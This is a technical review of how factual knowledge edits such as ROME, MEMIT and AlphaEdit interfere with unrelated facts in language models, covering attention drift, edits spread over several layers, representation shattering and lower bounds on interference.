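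The remedy, Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), keeps the edit. It adds a penalty to the search for the target value, based on the difference between a head's old and new attention weights. The penalty applies only to heads whose attention to the edited subject exceeds the highest level that any head in the same layer reached before the edit. SADR leaves the update formula and the key covariance unchanged, so it affects the update only through the residual δ.

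These are the results with ROME, in per cent. The last column is the share of the drop in score that SADR recovered:

| Model | Prompt | Unedited | ROME | ROME with SADR | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Different subject, edit not mentioned | 82.4 | 80.3 | 80.9 | 28 |
| GPT-J | Different subject, edit stated first | 62.0 | 30.4 | 49.4 | 60 |
| GPT-J | Edited subject, unrelated property | 79.7 | 11.9 | 27.8 | 23 |
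| Llama 3 8B | Different subject, edit not mentioned | 87.2 | 82.2 | 83.2 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | Different subject, edit stated first | 64.3 | 52.2 | 58.5 | 52 |
| Llama 3 8B | Edited subject, unrelated property | 92.7 | 29.4 | 47.7 | 29 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Different subject, edit not mentioned | 80.6 | 72.7 | 74.0 | 16 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Different subject, edit stated first | 58.3 | 8.8 | 35.0 | 53 |
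| GPT-NeoX 20B | Edited subject, unrelated property | 83.8 | 15.1 | 34.9 | 29 |

SADR recovered more than half of the loss when the prompt stated the edit first, but less than a third for other facts about the edited subject. Wang and colleagues suggest that an edit may erase or obscure other information about its subject, which restraining attention would not bring back.

Some of the recovery may come from weaker edits. Success on the edited prompts stayed above 99 per cent, but in GPT-J the new object's average probability on rephrased prompts fell from 77 to 54 per cent. Wang and colleagues checked this by weakening ordinary ROME edits in other ways, such as lowering the learning rate or stopping the search earlier. SADR gave a better balance between edit strength and specificity than any of these methods, so weaker edits are unlikely to explain the whole benefit.

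The search for the target value seems to cause much of the drift. In a test on 100 facts with GPT-2 XL, Wang and colleagues let the search optimise only the content that attention heads copied from the subject, and not the attention weights. About half of the edits still gave the new object a probability above 95 per cent. For these facts, the score on prompts that stated the edit first was 40.3 per cent, compared with 16.0 with ordinary ROME and 56.0 before editing. The remaining facts were harder to edit this way, and success on them fell from 98.4 to 71.4 per cent.

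### One mask for many edits

*One Mask to Rule Them All* makes the stronger claim that ROME and MEMIT edits work through excess attention. The evidence comes from a mask that sets selected entries of the edited matrix to zero. The researchers trained one mask on many edits at once to make the original object more probable than the new one, remove no more than about a tenth of the weights, and keep the model's predictions close to the unedited model's.

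Each combination of model and editor had its own mask. The ROME masks were trained on 3,000 single edits. The MEMIT masks used a batch of 1,000 edits and covered only the last edited layer. An edit counted as reversed if the original object became more probable than the new one. These are the results on edits that were not used in training:

| Editor and model | Weights removed from the layer | Edits reversed | Perplexity, unedited | Perplexity, edited | Perplexity, masked |
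|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 17.8 | 44.5 | 25.7 |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 9.5 | 9.6 | 10.1 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 7.4 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 17.8 | 17.9 | 19.0 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.5 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 7.4 | 7.7 | 7.7 |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the original object in at most 7 per cent of cases. For ten relations absent from training, the ROME masks also reversed 77 per cent of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59 per cent in Llama 3.2. Edits to very different facts therefore have something in common that a fixed set of weights can disrupt, and the original fact can still be recovered after the edit.

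The mask sets weights to zero, which deletes the original weights along with the edit's changes to them. In GPT-2 XL, the changes at the masked positions had a norm of 1.85, compared with 18.47 for the whole matrix, so most of the edit's weight change stayed in place. Some of the reversal could come from deleting original weights that the edit needs. Restoring the masked weights to their values before the edit, instead of zeroing them, would test this.

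The evidence for excess attention comes from breaking down the answer's logit (the model's raw score for that word) into each layer's contribution. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit raised the edited layer's contribution from 0.13 to 4.55, and attention layers soon afterwards also contributed far more than usual. In Llama 3.2, the main increase was in attention layers 19 to 21. Later MLPs contributed about as much to the new answer as they had to the original one. The mask removed the extra attention contributions in both models, and MEMIT edits showed a similar pattern.

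The analysis shows that attention layers carry the edit to the end of the prompt, but not that they attend more strongly to the subject. It measures contributions to the new answer rather than attention weights, and a head that attends to the subject as much as before will still contribute more if the subject's state now contains more information about that answer. Wang and colleagues' measurements provide better evidence of stronger attention to the subject.

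In another test, the researchers kept the mask in place while making ROME edits, and the success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent. They conclude that the mechanism is necessary for edits to succeed, but more than a third of the edits succeeded without it. Removing any tenth of a layer's weights might also hinder editing. The researchers compare their mask with other ways of choosing weights when reversing edits, but not when blocking them.

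SADR also provides evidence that many edits don't need excess attention. It penalises attention only above the highest level in the unedited model, and nearly all the edits still succeed. An edit probably still needs some attention to carry its new value to the end of the prompt.

In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied prompts on which edited models returned to the original answer, and found attention heads in later layers whose output favoured that answer. In Llama 3 8B Instruct edited with ROME, switching these heads off lowered the original answer's probability from 57.2 to 35.6 per cent and raised the new answer's from 16.5 to 20.7 per cent. However, the prompts began with text about the original answer, such as its name or a summary of its Wikipedia page. The heads may have copied the answer from that text, so the result is weak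 evidence that the model still stored the old fact.

None of the mask experiments tested unrelated facts. The only measure of wider damage was perplexity on Wikipedia text, which the mask lowered in two of the six cases and raised in the other four. The large improvement in GPT-2 XL is hard to interpret because the mask removed most of the edits along with the damage. Excess attention may have harmed the model's predictions on ordinary text, or the model may have improved only because the mask undid a harmful edit.

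### Prompts that do not mention the edited subject

If the edited subject is absent from the prompt, the heads have no edited token to attend to, so any attention drift must come from smaller changes at other tokens. *SUIT* (2025) found such changes on unedited CounterFact facts, where MEMIT, AlphaEdit and SUIT's own editor all altered the MLP output at the last token of the subject's name. This result does not show whether attention amplified the changes.

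SADR recovered only 16 to 28 per cent of the loss on these prompts, and in GPT-J the gain of 0.6 points was within the margin of error. A larger test with all 21,919 CounterFact facts showed a clearer gain, from 78.5 to 80.0 per cent, compared with 82.9 per cent before editing. Even this gain might be unrelated to attention on these prompts, because SADR changes δ, which alters the values of bystanders whether or not the attention heads change.

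The difference between the two kinds of damage is clearer with MEND. MEND lowered GPT-J's score on different subjects from 82.4 to 11.8 per cent when the prompt did not mention the edit. Adding the attention restriction to MEND's training raised the score for unrelated properties of the edited subject from 24.5 to 39.7 per cent, but raised the score on different subjects only to 11.9 per cent.

Attention drift is therefore a well-supported cause of errors when the prompt mentions the edited subject, at least after a single edit. Its role on other prompts is untested. Wang and colleagues' patching method could be used to test it by restoring the original attention weights on prompts about other subjects, leaving the edited matrix unchanged, and counting how many answers recover.

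### Edits to several layers

An edit to one layer can also disturb other facts by changing the keys that reach the next edited layer. Suppose MEMIT's edit at layer 3 changes a bystander's key at layer 4 from k to k + ε. If W is the layer-4 matrix and Δ is MEMIT's change to it, the bystander's value changes by:

(W + Δ)(k + ε) − Wk = Δk + Wε + Δε

The term Δk is the ordinary interference at layer 4, and Wε is the effect of the changed key on the original weights. The last term, Δε, arises only when both layers change. It can disturb a fact that layer 4's edit alone would not affect. If the update's row is (1, −½) and the bystander's key is (½, 1), the bystander receives none of δ. But if layer 3's edit shifts that key by (0.1, 0), the bystander receives a tenth of δ, in addition to the shift's effect on the original weights.

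MEMIT recomputes keys at each layer, but only for the facts being edited. *Consecutive Batch Model Editing with HooK Layers* (2024) has a similar step with the same limit. Neither calculation includes the changed keys of unrelated facts, so neither protects those facts.

Spreading an edit over several layers also makes its effect less predictable. MEMIT's even division of the residual would be exact if a change at layer 3 reached layer 8 unaltered. *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the attention and MLP layers in between respond to the change, so a single pass of edits often fails to bring the hidden state close enough to its target. *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* (2025) simulated each layer's share of the edit separately and found that a share contributed less to the new answer the further its layer was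 from the target layer. The lower layers may therefore add interference while contributing relatively little to the edit.

The interaction between layers can be large. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on 174 facts about subjects that the edits had not touched. For each fact, Anand supplied a passage that contradicted the answer the unedited model gave without it, then measured how widely the log-odds between the two answers varied from fact to fact. When the passages were false, the edits reduced this spread to 62 per cent of its original value, so the model's preference between the two answers depended less on the particular fact. Random weight changes of similar size left the spread at 98 per cent.

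Anand then applied MEMIT's changes to the five edited layers one at a time. Each change alone left the spread between 97 and 103 per cent of its original value. Any four together reduced it to between 79 and 85 per cent. All five reduced it by 38 per cent, although their separate effects add up to a reduction of about 3 per cent.

This interaction could come from changed keys or from a threshold in a later layer that only the combined change crosses. To separate these causes, an experimenter could apply all five updates while holding the keys at each edited layer at their original values. If the spread still fell to about 62 per cent, changed keys would not be the reason. The result concerns the choice between memory and a document, so it may not apply to questions that the model answers from memory alone.

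## Distorted geometry among entity representations

Language models often arrange their representations of related entities in an orderly shape. For example, the hidden states for the months of the year form a ring in Llama 3.1 405B. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) propose that editing does damage by distorting such shapes, which they call "representation shattering". In their account, a model can use positions on the ring to answer many questions, such as which month comes three months after May. Changing one answer requires distorting the shape, and this spoils answers about entities that nobody edited.

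They also predict that the damage grows with the distance on the surface between the old and new answers, so changing "December" to "November" should do less harm than changing it to "July".

### A model trained on three rings

Nishi and colleagues tested this on an artificial world of 2,048 numbered entities, which they placed in three random circular orders. In each order, eight relations link every entity to its neighbours one to four steps away in both directions, giving 24 relations and 49,152 facts in total. Because the orders are independent, neighbours in one are usually hundreds of steps apart in another.

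Before any edit, a 2-layer transformer trained on random walks through these facts recalled 94 to 99 per cent of the facts it had seen in training, depending on the order. It did equally well on facts it could only infer from their reverse, and correctly answered 79 to 94 per cent of questions that combined two relations in a new way. During training, the hidden states for each relation formed a ring that matched the circular order.

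The ROME edits changed the MLP in the first layer because causal tracing pointed to it. The ring appears later, in the output of the second layer's attention at the relation's token. An edit therefore changes the representations from which the model computes the ring.

Some edits corrected a fact the model had learned wrongly. Others replaced a correct answer with an entity one to four steps away from it, with 25 edits at each distance. The three orders took turns in three roles. One contained the edited fact, another supplied the facts the editor used to limit side effects, and the editor ignored the third.

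### How to measure the distortion

Let D₀ be the matrix of distances between the hidden states of every pair of entities before the edit, and D\* the same matrix afterwards. The distortion is:

R = ‖D\* − D₀‖ / ‖D₀‖

where ‖D‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose four entities lie at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and an edit moves the first onto the third. Only the distance between those two changes, from 2 to 0, and R is √(8/32) = 0.5.

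Moving one entity changes R much less in a large ring. If one of 2,048 points jumps to the opposite side of a circle, R is only about 0.027. A value of 0.22 means either that many points moved or that a few moved very far, since one point about 11 radii from the centre would be enough. R also doesn't distinguish changes in size from changes in shape. If the whole ring doubles in size, R is 1, although the entities keep their order and normalisation in the next layer could undo much of the change.

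The published values run from about 2 to 29, and the paper does not state whether they are percentages. As plain ratios, they would mean the ring had expanded greatly, because shrinking alone cannot raise R above 1. Percentages seem more plausible, since edits with a value of 1.8 barely reduce the model's recall.

### What ROME did to the model

These are the average losses in recall, in percentage points, with the distortion for the edited order and for the order that the editor ignored:

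| Edit | Recall lost, edited order | Recall lost, order used to limit side effects | Recall lost, ignored order | Distortion, edited order | Distortion, ignored order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 22.0 | 22.6 | 21.8 | – | – |
| Falsehood, distance 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Falsehood, distance 2 | 67.0 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| Falsehood, distance 3 | 77.1 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 26.2 | 26.5 |
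| Falsehood, distance 4 | 77.9 | 75.4 | 77.9 | 27.9 | 28.7 |

Nearly all of this loss is on facts about other subjects, because each subject has only 24 of the 49,152 facts. It is also true interference, because the other two circular orders lost just as much as the edited one, although the edit has no logical consequences for them. Questions that combined two relations lost slightly more than simple recall did, falling 30 to 32 points after a correction.

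Correcting an error did more harm than inserting a falsehood at distance 1, probably because the corrections covered a range of distances. Nishi and colleagues do not report those distances. If three in ten corrections did as much damage as a distance-2 falsehood and the rest as little as a distance-1 falsehood, the average loss would be about 21 points. The damage did vary widely between corrections, and it correlated strongly with the distortion (r² = 0.905).

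The damage varies less smoothly with distance than the hypothesis implies. Almost all of it appears between distances 1 and 2, and then the curve flattens. This looks more like a threshold effect than distortion proportional to the displacement.

The published plots of broken rings are weaker evidence than these numbers. To make the rings easier to see, Nishi and colleagues plotted only some of the entities, chosen partly from the edited model's answers. When those answers are wrong, the plot shows different entities as well as different positions.

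### Three other editors

In further tests with the same model, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET did less damage than ROME. After a correction, recall on the ignored order fell by 6.5 points with MEMIT, 3.8 with AlphaEdit and 2.0 with PMET. Falsehoods at distance 1 cost about one point with each of them. Larger distances still broke the model:

| Editor | Recall lost, distance 2 | Recall lost, distance 3 | Recall lost, distance 4 | Distortion, distance 2 | Distortion, distance 3 | Distortion, distance 4 |
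|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 67.0 | 76.1 | 77.9 | 21.9 | 26.5 | 28.7 |
| MEMIT | 51.9 | 64.0 | 70.3 | 7.5 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 47.5 | 59.6 | 66.1 | 6.9 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| PMET | 43.4 | 44.3 | 52.7 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

The link between distance and distortion holds from distance 1 to distance 2. From distance 3 to distance 4, however, distortion fell with MEMIT and AlphaEdit while the loss of recall grew by more than 6 points, although Nishi and colleagues say that the link "still robustly holds for all methods". The same amount of distortion also comes with different amounts of damage. At distance 4, ROME distorted the ignored order almost four times as much as MEMIT did but lowered recall by only 8 points more.

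ROME, MEMIT and PMET all had a distortion between 1.8 and 1.9 at distance 1, although their values differed more than threefold at distance 2. A value near 1.8 may therefore be mostly measurement noise. Measuring the unedited model twice, with different random contexts, would test this.

### Geometry or a harder push

In their summary for general readers, Nishi and colleagues say that the degree of shattering predicts the drop in accuracy, but shattering can be measured only after the edit, from the edited model's hidden states. Those states are very close to the output, with only one MLP and the final readout still to come. If the states for many entities have moved at that point, wrong answers are almost certain, whatever moved them. The high r² shows that the damage is already present in the second layer's attention output, but does not identify its cause.

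The variation in distance is better evidence, because the experimenters chose it. Nishi and colleagues regard it as an approximate intervention on the geometry and as "compelling evidence for a causal link", though they do not claim formal proof. But distance probably changes the size of the edit too. Their search for the target value runs for at least 5 steps, then stops once the model predicts the new entity or after 500 steps. An entity further from the old answer may need a larger change. With the step size they used, each coordinate of the value can move by roughly 0.005 in 5 steps and 0.5 in 500. The residual δ could therefore be up to a hundred times longer for some edits than for others, but the paper does not report its length.

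A longer residual would harm every other fact in this model because the model is so narrow. Its hidden states have 24 dimensions, and its keys have 96 if it uses the usual fourfold widening. For random keys, the interference coefficient is then typically about 0.10, compared with 0.008 in GPT-J, so the average other fact would receive about a tenth of δ. The answers are also close together. On a plain circle, 2,048 evenly spaced entities are about 0.003 radii apart, so a tiny shift along the circle is enough to reach the wrong one.

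The results for the other two orders fit this reading better than the geometric one. A distance-1 falsehood puts the new answer next to the old one on the edited ring, but the same two entities are typically about 500 steps apart on the other rings. If displacement broke a ring, the other rings might have broken even at distance 1, but they lost under 2 points. At every distance, the losses were almost equal across all three rings. The simplest account is that distance on the edited ring determines how large a change ROME has to make, and that this change then affects most entities through the first layer, whichever ring a question depends on.

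Errors in estimating the key covariance C probably don't cause the distortion, because Nishi and colleagues used 100,000 inputs from the kind of data the model was trained on, about a thousand times the probable number of key dimensions.

A control could distinguish the two accounts. The experimenter would replace the residual from a distance-4 edit with a random vector of the same length and apply it with the same ROME row. If recall fell just as far, the residual's length would explain the damage. If recall stayed intact, the residual's direction would matter, which would support the geometric account. An easier check would be to compare edits at different distances whose residuals happen to have the same length.

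Nishi and colleagues present their account as compatible with the overlapping-keys explanation. They suggest that superposition places unrelated facts in overlapping subspaces and that local weight changes then deform the shapes in those subspaces. On that view, the overlap still lets the interference spread, and shattering is how that interference appears further along in the model.

### Months and cities in real models

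Nishi and colleagues tested a full-sized model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, with prompts such as "January is followed eight months later by the month of". They used MEMIT to make 36 edits in batches of four, covering all twelve months and gaps of eight, nine and ten months. Each edit changed the answer to a month that was one, two or three months too early. They edited in series because earlier studies had detected damage most reliably that way.

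As the distance grew from one month to three, the ring of months at layer 19 became more distorted, and the model's score on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, gradually fell. The number and order of edits stayed the same, so they cannot explain the trend.

The residuals may still have grown with the distance, as in the small model. The experiment measured the ring of months but tested ability on MMLU-Redux, where few questions depend on counting months, so the broken ring can hardly explain the drop in score. For the geometric account to hold, many other shapes must have broken at the same time, and Nishi and colleagues measured none of them. One large weight change could have distorted the ring and separately lowered the score.

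The 36 edits also differ from the single falsehoods in the small model because together they teach a consistent rule, which is to answer one, two or three months too early. A model could in principle follow that rule without disturbing the order of the months.

Distortion also increased with distance in Mamba 2.8B, a language model that is not a transformer. Its developers had not trained it to follow instructions, so Nishi and colleagues could not use MMLU-Redux to test whether it had lost abilities.

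They also tested knowledge that isn't circular, using ROME to move 25 European cities to other countries in GPT-2 XL. Cities and countries form a tree, but no tree was visible in the hidden states. They therefore measured distances directly between the model's representations of countries, where Spain is closer to France than the United Kingdom is. Moving a city to the furthest of the other four countries caused on average 1.15 times as much distortion as moving it to the nearest. This effect is much weaker than the increase in the small model, and they did not measure whether the model gave more wrong answers. They call the result preliminary.

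### Why another synthetic model barely suffered

ROME edits did almost no damage to facts about other subjects in the small transformers that Takahashi and colleagues trained on invented facts. But in the experiment with three rings, a single edit could destroy two thirds of the facts the model had learned.

| | Nishi and colleagues | Takahashi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | 2,048 | 200, with five names each |
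| Graph | three rings | random or power-law |
| Layers | 2 | 6, 12 or 24 |
| Dimensions of the hidden state | 24 | at least 768, if they kept GPT-2's standard widths |
| New object | one to four steps from the old one | a newly introduced entity |
| Losses among facts about other subjects | about 2 to 78 points | under 1 per cent |

The most important difference is probably the width of the models. In a model with 768 dimensions, the keys would have 3,072 dimensions, more than the 1,000 subject names in the world that Takahashi and colleagues built. The editor then has room to treat those names almost separately. The ring model, by contrast, has about 21 subjects for each key dimension. Hu and colleagues also found weaker overlaps in larger real models.

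But width cannot fully explain the difference, because ROME's updates also reached other subjects in the wide models and changed hardly any of their answers. Those models had 5 to 23 layers after the edited one, while the ring model had only one. Their hidden states also had much more space between answers than those of the ring model, which had thousands of answers packed tightly together.

The structure of the graph could also matter. On a ring, the model can answer questions about every entity with one shared procedure, such as moving three steps clockwise, so damage to that procedure affects all the answers. A random graph allows no such procedure, so the model has to store most facts individually. The geometric account predicts that this difference should matter, and it may be right.

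The edits also differed in the kind of answer they pushed towards. Takahashi and colleagues introduced a new entity as the object. If that entity did not appear in training, the push towards it may have been mostly outside the directions that distinguish the trained entities, whereas a push from one point on a ring towards another runs along exactly those directions.

No experiment separates these differences. The obvious test is to train models of both widths on both kinds of graph, with the same number of layers and entities, and apply the same edits. If the wide model's other facts survived the edits on the rings, the shape of the graph could not be the main cause. If the edits damaged those facts on the rings but not on the random graph, that would be the best evidence so far for the geometric account.

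Large language models resemble the wide synthetic models more closely. A single ROME edit lowered GPT-J's score on neighbouring subjects by only about 4 points. In Llama 3 8B, Zhang and colleagues found the damage concentrated on the edited subject's other facts, as in the random graphs. The ring model exaggerates how much one edit harms unrelated subjects. It may better resemble a large model after thousands of edits, but nobody has shown that the damage then takes the same form.

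### Later work

No one seems to have independently replicated the ring experiment as of October 2026. The closest later evidence comes from Ren and colleagues, who measured how far edits push hidden states beyond their normal variation in each direction. For several editing methods, larger deviations were associated with less successful edits and more damage to unrelated facts during sequential editing. They note that a large deviation is a structural risk but does not directly imply a failure. Their measure concerns the variation of single states, not the distances between entities, so it does not test whether rings or other shapes break.

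*ManiEdit* (2026) bases an editor on the hypothesis. It assumes that the keys lie near a low-dimensional surface, which the down-projection maps to another surface of values, and it tries to make each edit shift the surface only locally. Good results alone would not confirm the hypothesis, because an update that preserves the positions of other entities also changes their values less. To show that geometry matters separately from the size of these changes, the editor would have to outperform one that changes those values by the same total amount without regard to the surface.

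## How much interference is unavoidable

A better editor could remove any interference that comes from a poor estimate of C or a badly chosen update. Some interference would remain because a matrix is linear. In the three-key layer, (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the change in its value is the sum of the changes in theirs. If an edit changes the value of (1, 0) by δ, at least one of the other two values must change too.

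### Leverage and the lower bound

Let K contain all the stored keys, including the edited key k, and let C = KKᵀ. Take one row r of the weight change Δ. It adds r · kⱼ to one coordinate of the value for each key kⱼ, so the squared changes in that coordinate add up to rᵀCr over all keys. For the edited key, r · k must equal the matching coordinate of δ, written δᵣ. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the vectors C^(½)r and C^(−½)k gives:

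δᵣ² = (r · k)² ≤ (rᵀCr)(kᵀC⁻¹k) = h × rᵀCr

where h = kᵀC⁻¹k is the leverage of the edited key. The squared changes in this coordinate therefore add up to at least δᵣ²/h. Adding up all the rows gives a total of at least ‖δ‖²/h. The edited key accounts for ‖δ‖² of this, which leaves:

total squared change to the other values ≥ ‖δ‖²(1/h − 1)

ROME with the correct C reaches this minimum. In the three-key layer, the leverage of (1, 0) is ⅔, so the minimum is ½‖δ‖². ROME moves each of the other two values by a distance of ½‖δ‖, and the squares of these distances add up to ½‖δ‖².

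Leverage is a term from regression, where it measures how strongly a data point determines its own fitted value. For a stored key, it lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 only if the key is not a linear combination of the other stored keys. In that case, an editor can find a row whose dot product is 1 with the edited key and 0 with all the others. If all the stored keys are linearly independent, such a row exists for every key and the bound is zero. Removing (0, 1) from the three-key layer leaves two linearly independent keys, so the row (1, −1) can edit (1, 0) without changing the value of (1, 1).

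The bound can overstate the harm to other facts when a key occurs many times. In the layer with a hundred copies of (1, 0) and one (0, 1), each copy of (1, 0) has a leverage of 0.01, so the bound is 99‖δ‖². All of that change is in the outputs for the other copies of the edited key. If those copies are mentions of the same subject, most of their outputs are supposed to change.

### The size of the minimum

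If the keys span all m dimensions, their leverages add up to m, because the sum is the trace of C⁻¹C. The average leverage of n keys is therefore m/n. An edit to a key with average leverage must change the other values by at least this much, as a root mean square:

‖δ‖ × √((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

GPT-2 XL's keys have 6,400 dimensions. These are the results for different numbers of equally weighted keys:

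| Stored keys | Average leverage | Total squared change ÷ ‖δ‖² | Change per other value, as a share of δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,400 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7,000 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.4% |
| 12,800 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9% |
| 64,000 | 0.1 | 9 | 1.2% |
| 44,000,000 | 0.00015 | 6,874 | 1.25% |

The numbers of keys are assumptions and the rest is arithmetic, not measurement. The last row uses the size of MEMIT's Wikipedia sample.

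With 64,000 keys, a thousand edits of equal size would move a typical value by about 38 per cent of the length of δ if their effects were unrelated, and by about 12 times that length if the shifts all pointed the same way.

Once a layer stores more than a few multiples of m keys, the change per value levels off at about 1/√m of δ, so estimating it doesn't require an exact count of the keys. Rearranging the keys does not reduce the average interference. If some keys have more than the average leverage, others must have less, and the extra interference from editing the low-leverage keys outweighs the reduction from editing the high-leverage ones.

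Under the 1/√m limit, wider layers should have less interference per fact. Hu and colleagues' heatmaps of interference coefficients look cleaner in larger models, but we can't tell from their kurtosis figures whether the coefficients shrink at the predicted rate.

The number of answers a model loses does not closely follow the prediction. After a single ROME edit, GPT-J lost 4.1 points on neighbouring subjects and GPT-2 XL lost 2.7, although GPT-J's keys are more than twice as wide. After 2,000 AlphaEdit edits, GPT-J lost less than GPT-2 XL, as predicted (8 points against 12), but Llama 3 8B lost 22 even though its keys are nearly as wide as GPT-J's. Width alone cannot predict the damage because the length of δ and the response of later layers also differ between models.

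### Published lower bounds

Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *TANSAR*, prove a closely related bound for an associative memory built as a sum of outer products, one for each key and its value. For n keys of length 1 in d dimensions, with orthogonal values of length 1, the mean squared error in a recalled value is at least n/d − 1. The proof uses the n × n matrix of dot products between the keys. Its diagonal entries sum to n and its rank is at most d, so its squared entries must sum to at least n²/d. Dividing the error bound by n − 1, the number of other keys, gives the same minimum per value as the formula above.

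They also measured how far the mean squared error rises above the minimum when keys are correlated. With 4,096 artificial keys in 1,024 dimensions, the minimum error is 3.0. Keys pointing in random directions gave an error of 4.0, and keys clustered by topic gave 17.3. Subtracting the average from the clustered keys reduced this to 10.2. Real keys also share components, so an editor that ignores their covariance could do far more damage than is unavoidable.

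*The Deterministic Horizon* states a lower bound specifically for fact editing: an edit changes the value of a random other feature by at least (c/√d)(1 − 1/α)‖δ‖ on average, where d is the model's width, α is the number of features per dimension and c is a constant close to 1. The dependence on width agrees with the calculation above, but the proof has a gap. It starts from an update that disturbs every other feature by about 1/√d, then assumes that a correction can cancel this disturbance for as many features as there are dimensions and leave it unchanged for the rest.

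Least squares instead spreads the remaining change over all the features. Cancelling the change completely for some features can increase it for others. For example, when an edit to (1, 0) is made to leave (0, 1) unchanged, the change to (1, 1) increases.

From this bound, the thesis derives a limit on the number of sequential edits:

K\* = τ√d / (cη(1 − 1/α))

where τ is the tolerated disturbance and η is the average size of an edit. For Llama 2 7B, the limit is 12.8 edits. The derivation assumes independent edits, whose combined effect grows with the square root of their number, but the formula adds up their effects as if they all pointed the same way. With the thesis's own constants, independent edits would reach the tolerance only after about 85, and the limit would grow in proportion to d instead of √d.

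The observed limits for ROME closely match the formula. They rise from 5 edits in GPT-2 Small (4.7 predicted) to 13 in Llama 2 7B, which supports the idea that wider models tolerate more edits. But in the thesis, the tolerance was chosen so that exceeding it would cause measurable forgetting of TriviaQA facts. Tolerances between 0.05 and 0.15 would give predictions from 6 to 19 edits for Llama 2.

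The prediction for MEMIT was much less accurate. The formula gives a limit of 38 edits spread over three layers. According to the thesis, the model kept at least 90 per cent of its TriviaQA answers until about 25 edits, but the table in the thesis shows 90.4 per cent after 15 edits and 83.7 per cent after 25. The limit is better read as a rough description of how quickly particular editors cause forgetting than as a proven ceiling.

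### What the bound assumes

The bound holds for every change to the matrix that gives the edited key exactly δ, whatever formula produced the change and even if the editor's C is wrong. An accurate C only helps the editor get close to the minimum.

The bound depends on which keys deserve protection. It gives a comma's key the same weight as a city's, but an editor could protect the city's value better by letting the comma's value change more. Weighting the keys differently shifts the damage between them without removing it. Suppose that in the three-key layer the squared change for (1, 1) counts a hundred times as much as the squared change for (0, 1). The best edit to (1, 0) then changes the value of (1, 1) by only 1 per cent of δ, but changes the value of (0, 1) by 99 per cent of δ.

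FisherEdit applies a similar idea to individual weights. Yang and colleagues report that perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose from 10.83 after 200 edits to only 11.11 after 1,000, a smaller increase than with AlphaEdit. The two editors scored about the same on neighbouring subjects, so choosing what to protect seems to have helped with ordinary text more than with similar facts.

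Protecting only a few keys is not a useful way to avoid the bound. With a sample of about m keys, an editor can leave the sampled values almost unchanged, but Gupta and colleagues' edited models answered at chance level at that sample size because nothing protected the other keys.

Even a list limited to known facts can be too long to protect completely. CounterFact has 21,919 facts about roughly 20,000 subjects, while GPT-J's keys have 16,384 dimensions. If all those subjects had different keys that together spanned the space, an average edit would have to change the other subjects' values by about 0.3 per cent of δ.

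The bound also applies to one matrix at a time, and spreading an edit over several layers can reduce the interference. Suppose each of five layers supplies a fifth of the change. If a bystander's interference coefficients in those layers have the same size but unrelated signs, its total shift is typically 45 per cent of what a single-layer edit would cause. The shift is not reduced if the bystander's key overlaps the edited subject's key equally in every layer. This calculation leaves out how edits in lower layers change the keys above them.

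### Changed values and wrong answers

Changing a value does not necessarily change the answer, because a language model outputs the token with the highest score, and the right token can still have the highest score even if every score changes. Research on associative memories shows how large the difference between changing values and changing answers can be.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, studied a d × d matrix that maps random input vectors to random output vectors. The recalled answer is the output vector that has the largest dot product with the matrix's result. The matrix can store about d² associations, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the correct output only has to score highest, but only about d if it must return an arbitrary exact value for every input. Storing more than d associations requires input vectors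 that overlap, because at most d can be orthogonal, and this overlap causes interference.

Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, found the exact limit for large memories with random Gaussian vectors:

d² = 2n ln n

Their informal explanation is that the right output has a score of about 1, while the wrong outputs have scores that vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of about √n/d. The largest of n such scores is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above zero, and errors become unavoidable when that score reaches 1. With 1,000 dimensions, the limit is about 46,500 associations, compared with 1,000 if the output values must be exact. For a matrix the shape of GPT-2 XL's down-projection (6,400 inputs and 1,600 outputs), the same informal argument gives a limit of roughly 400,000.

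The simplest of these memories also shows that edits can change every value without causing any errors. Its matrix W is the sum of ukᵀ over all associations, where k is the input vector and u is the output vector. To change one association's output from u to u′, add (u′ − u)kᵀ. This shifts the value for every overlapping key, but the result is exactly the matrix built from the corrected list. If that matrix gives no errors when built from scratch, it gives none when reached by editing, however many edits were made. Barnfield and colleagues prove that this construction works for n associations in d dimensions if d² is somewhat more than 8n ln n, which allows about 13,000 associations in 1,000 dimensions.

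Abdulla and colleagues tested the same kind of memory with correlated keys. In the layer with 4,096 topic-clustered keys, the error in a recalled value was typically about four times as long as the value, yet the memory chose the right output 99.5 per cent of the time. They also deleted 50 associations for each type of key from a memory of 1,024 keys. The value for the most similar remaining key moved by 8 to 18 per cent on average, but no answer changed.

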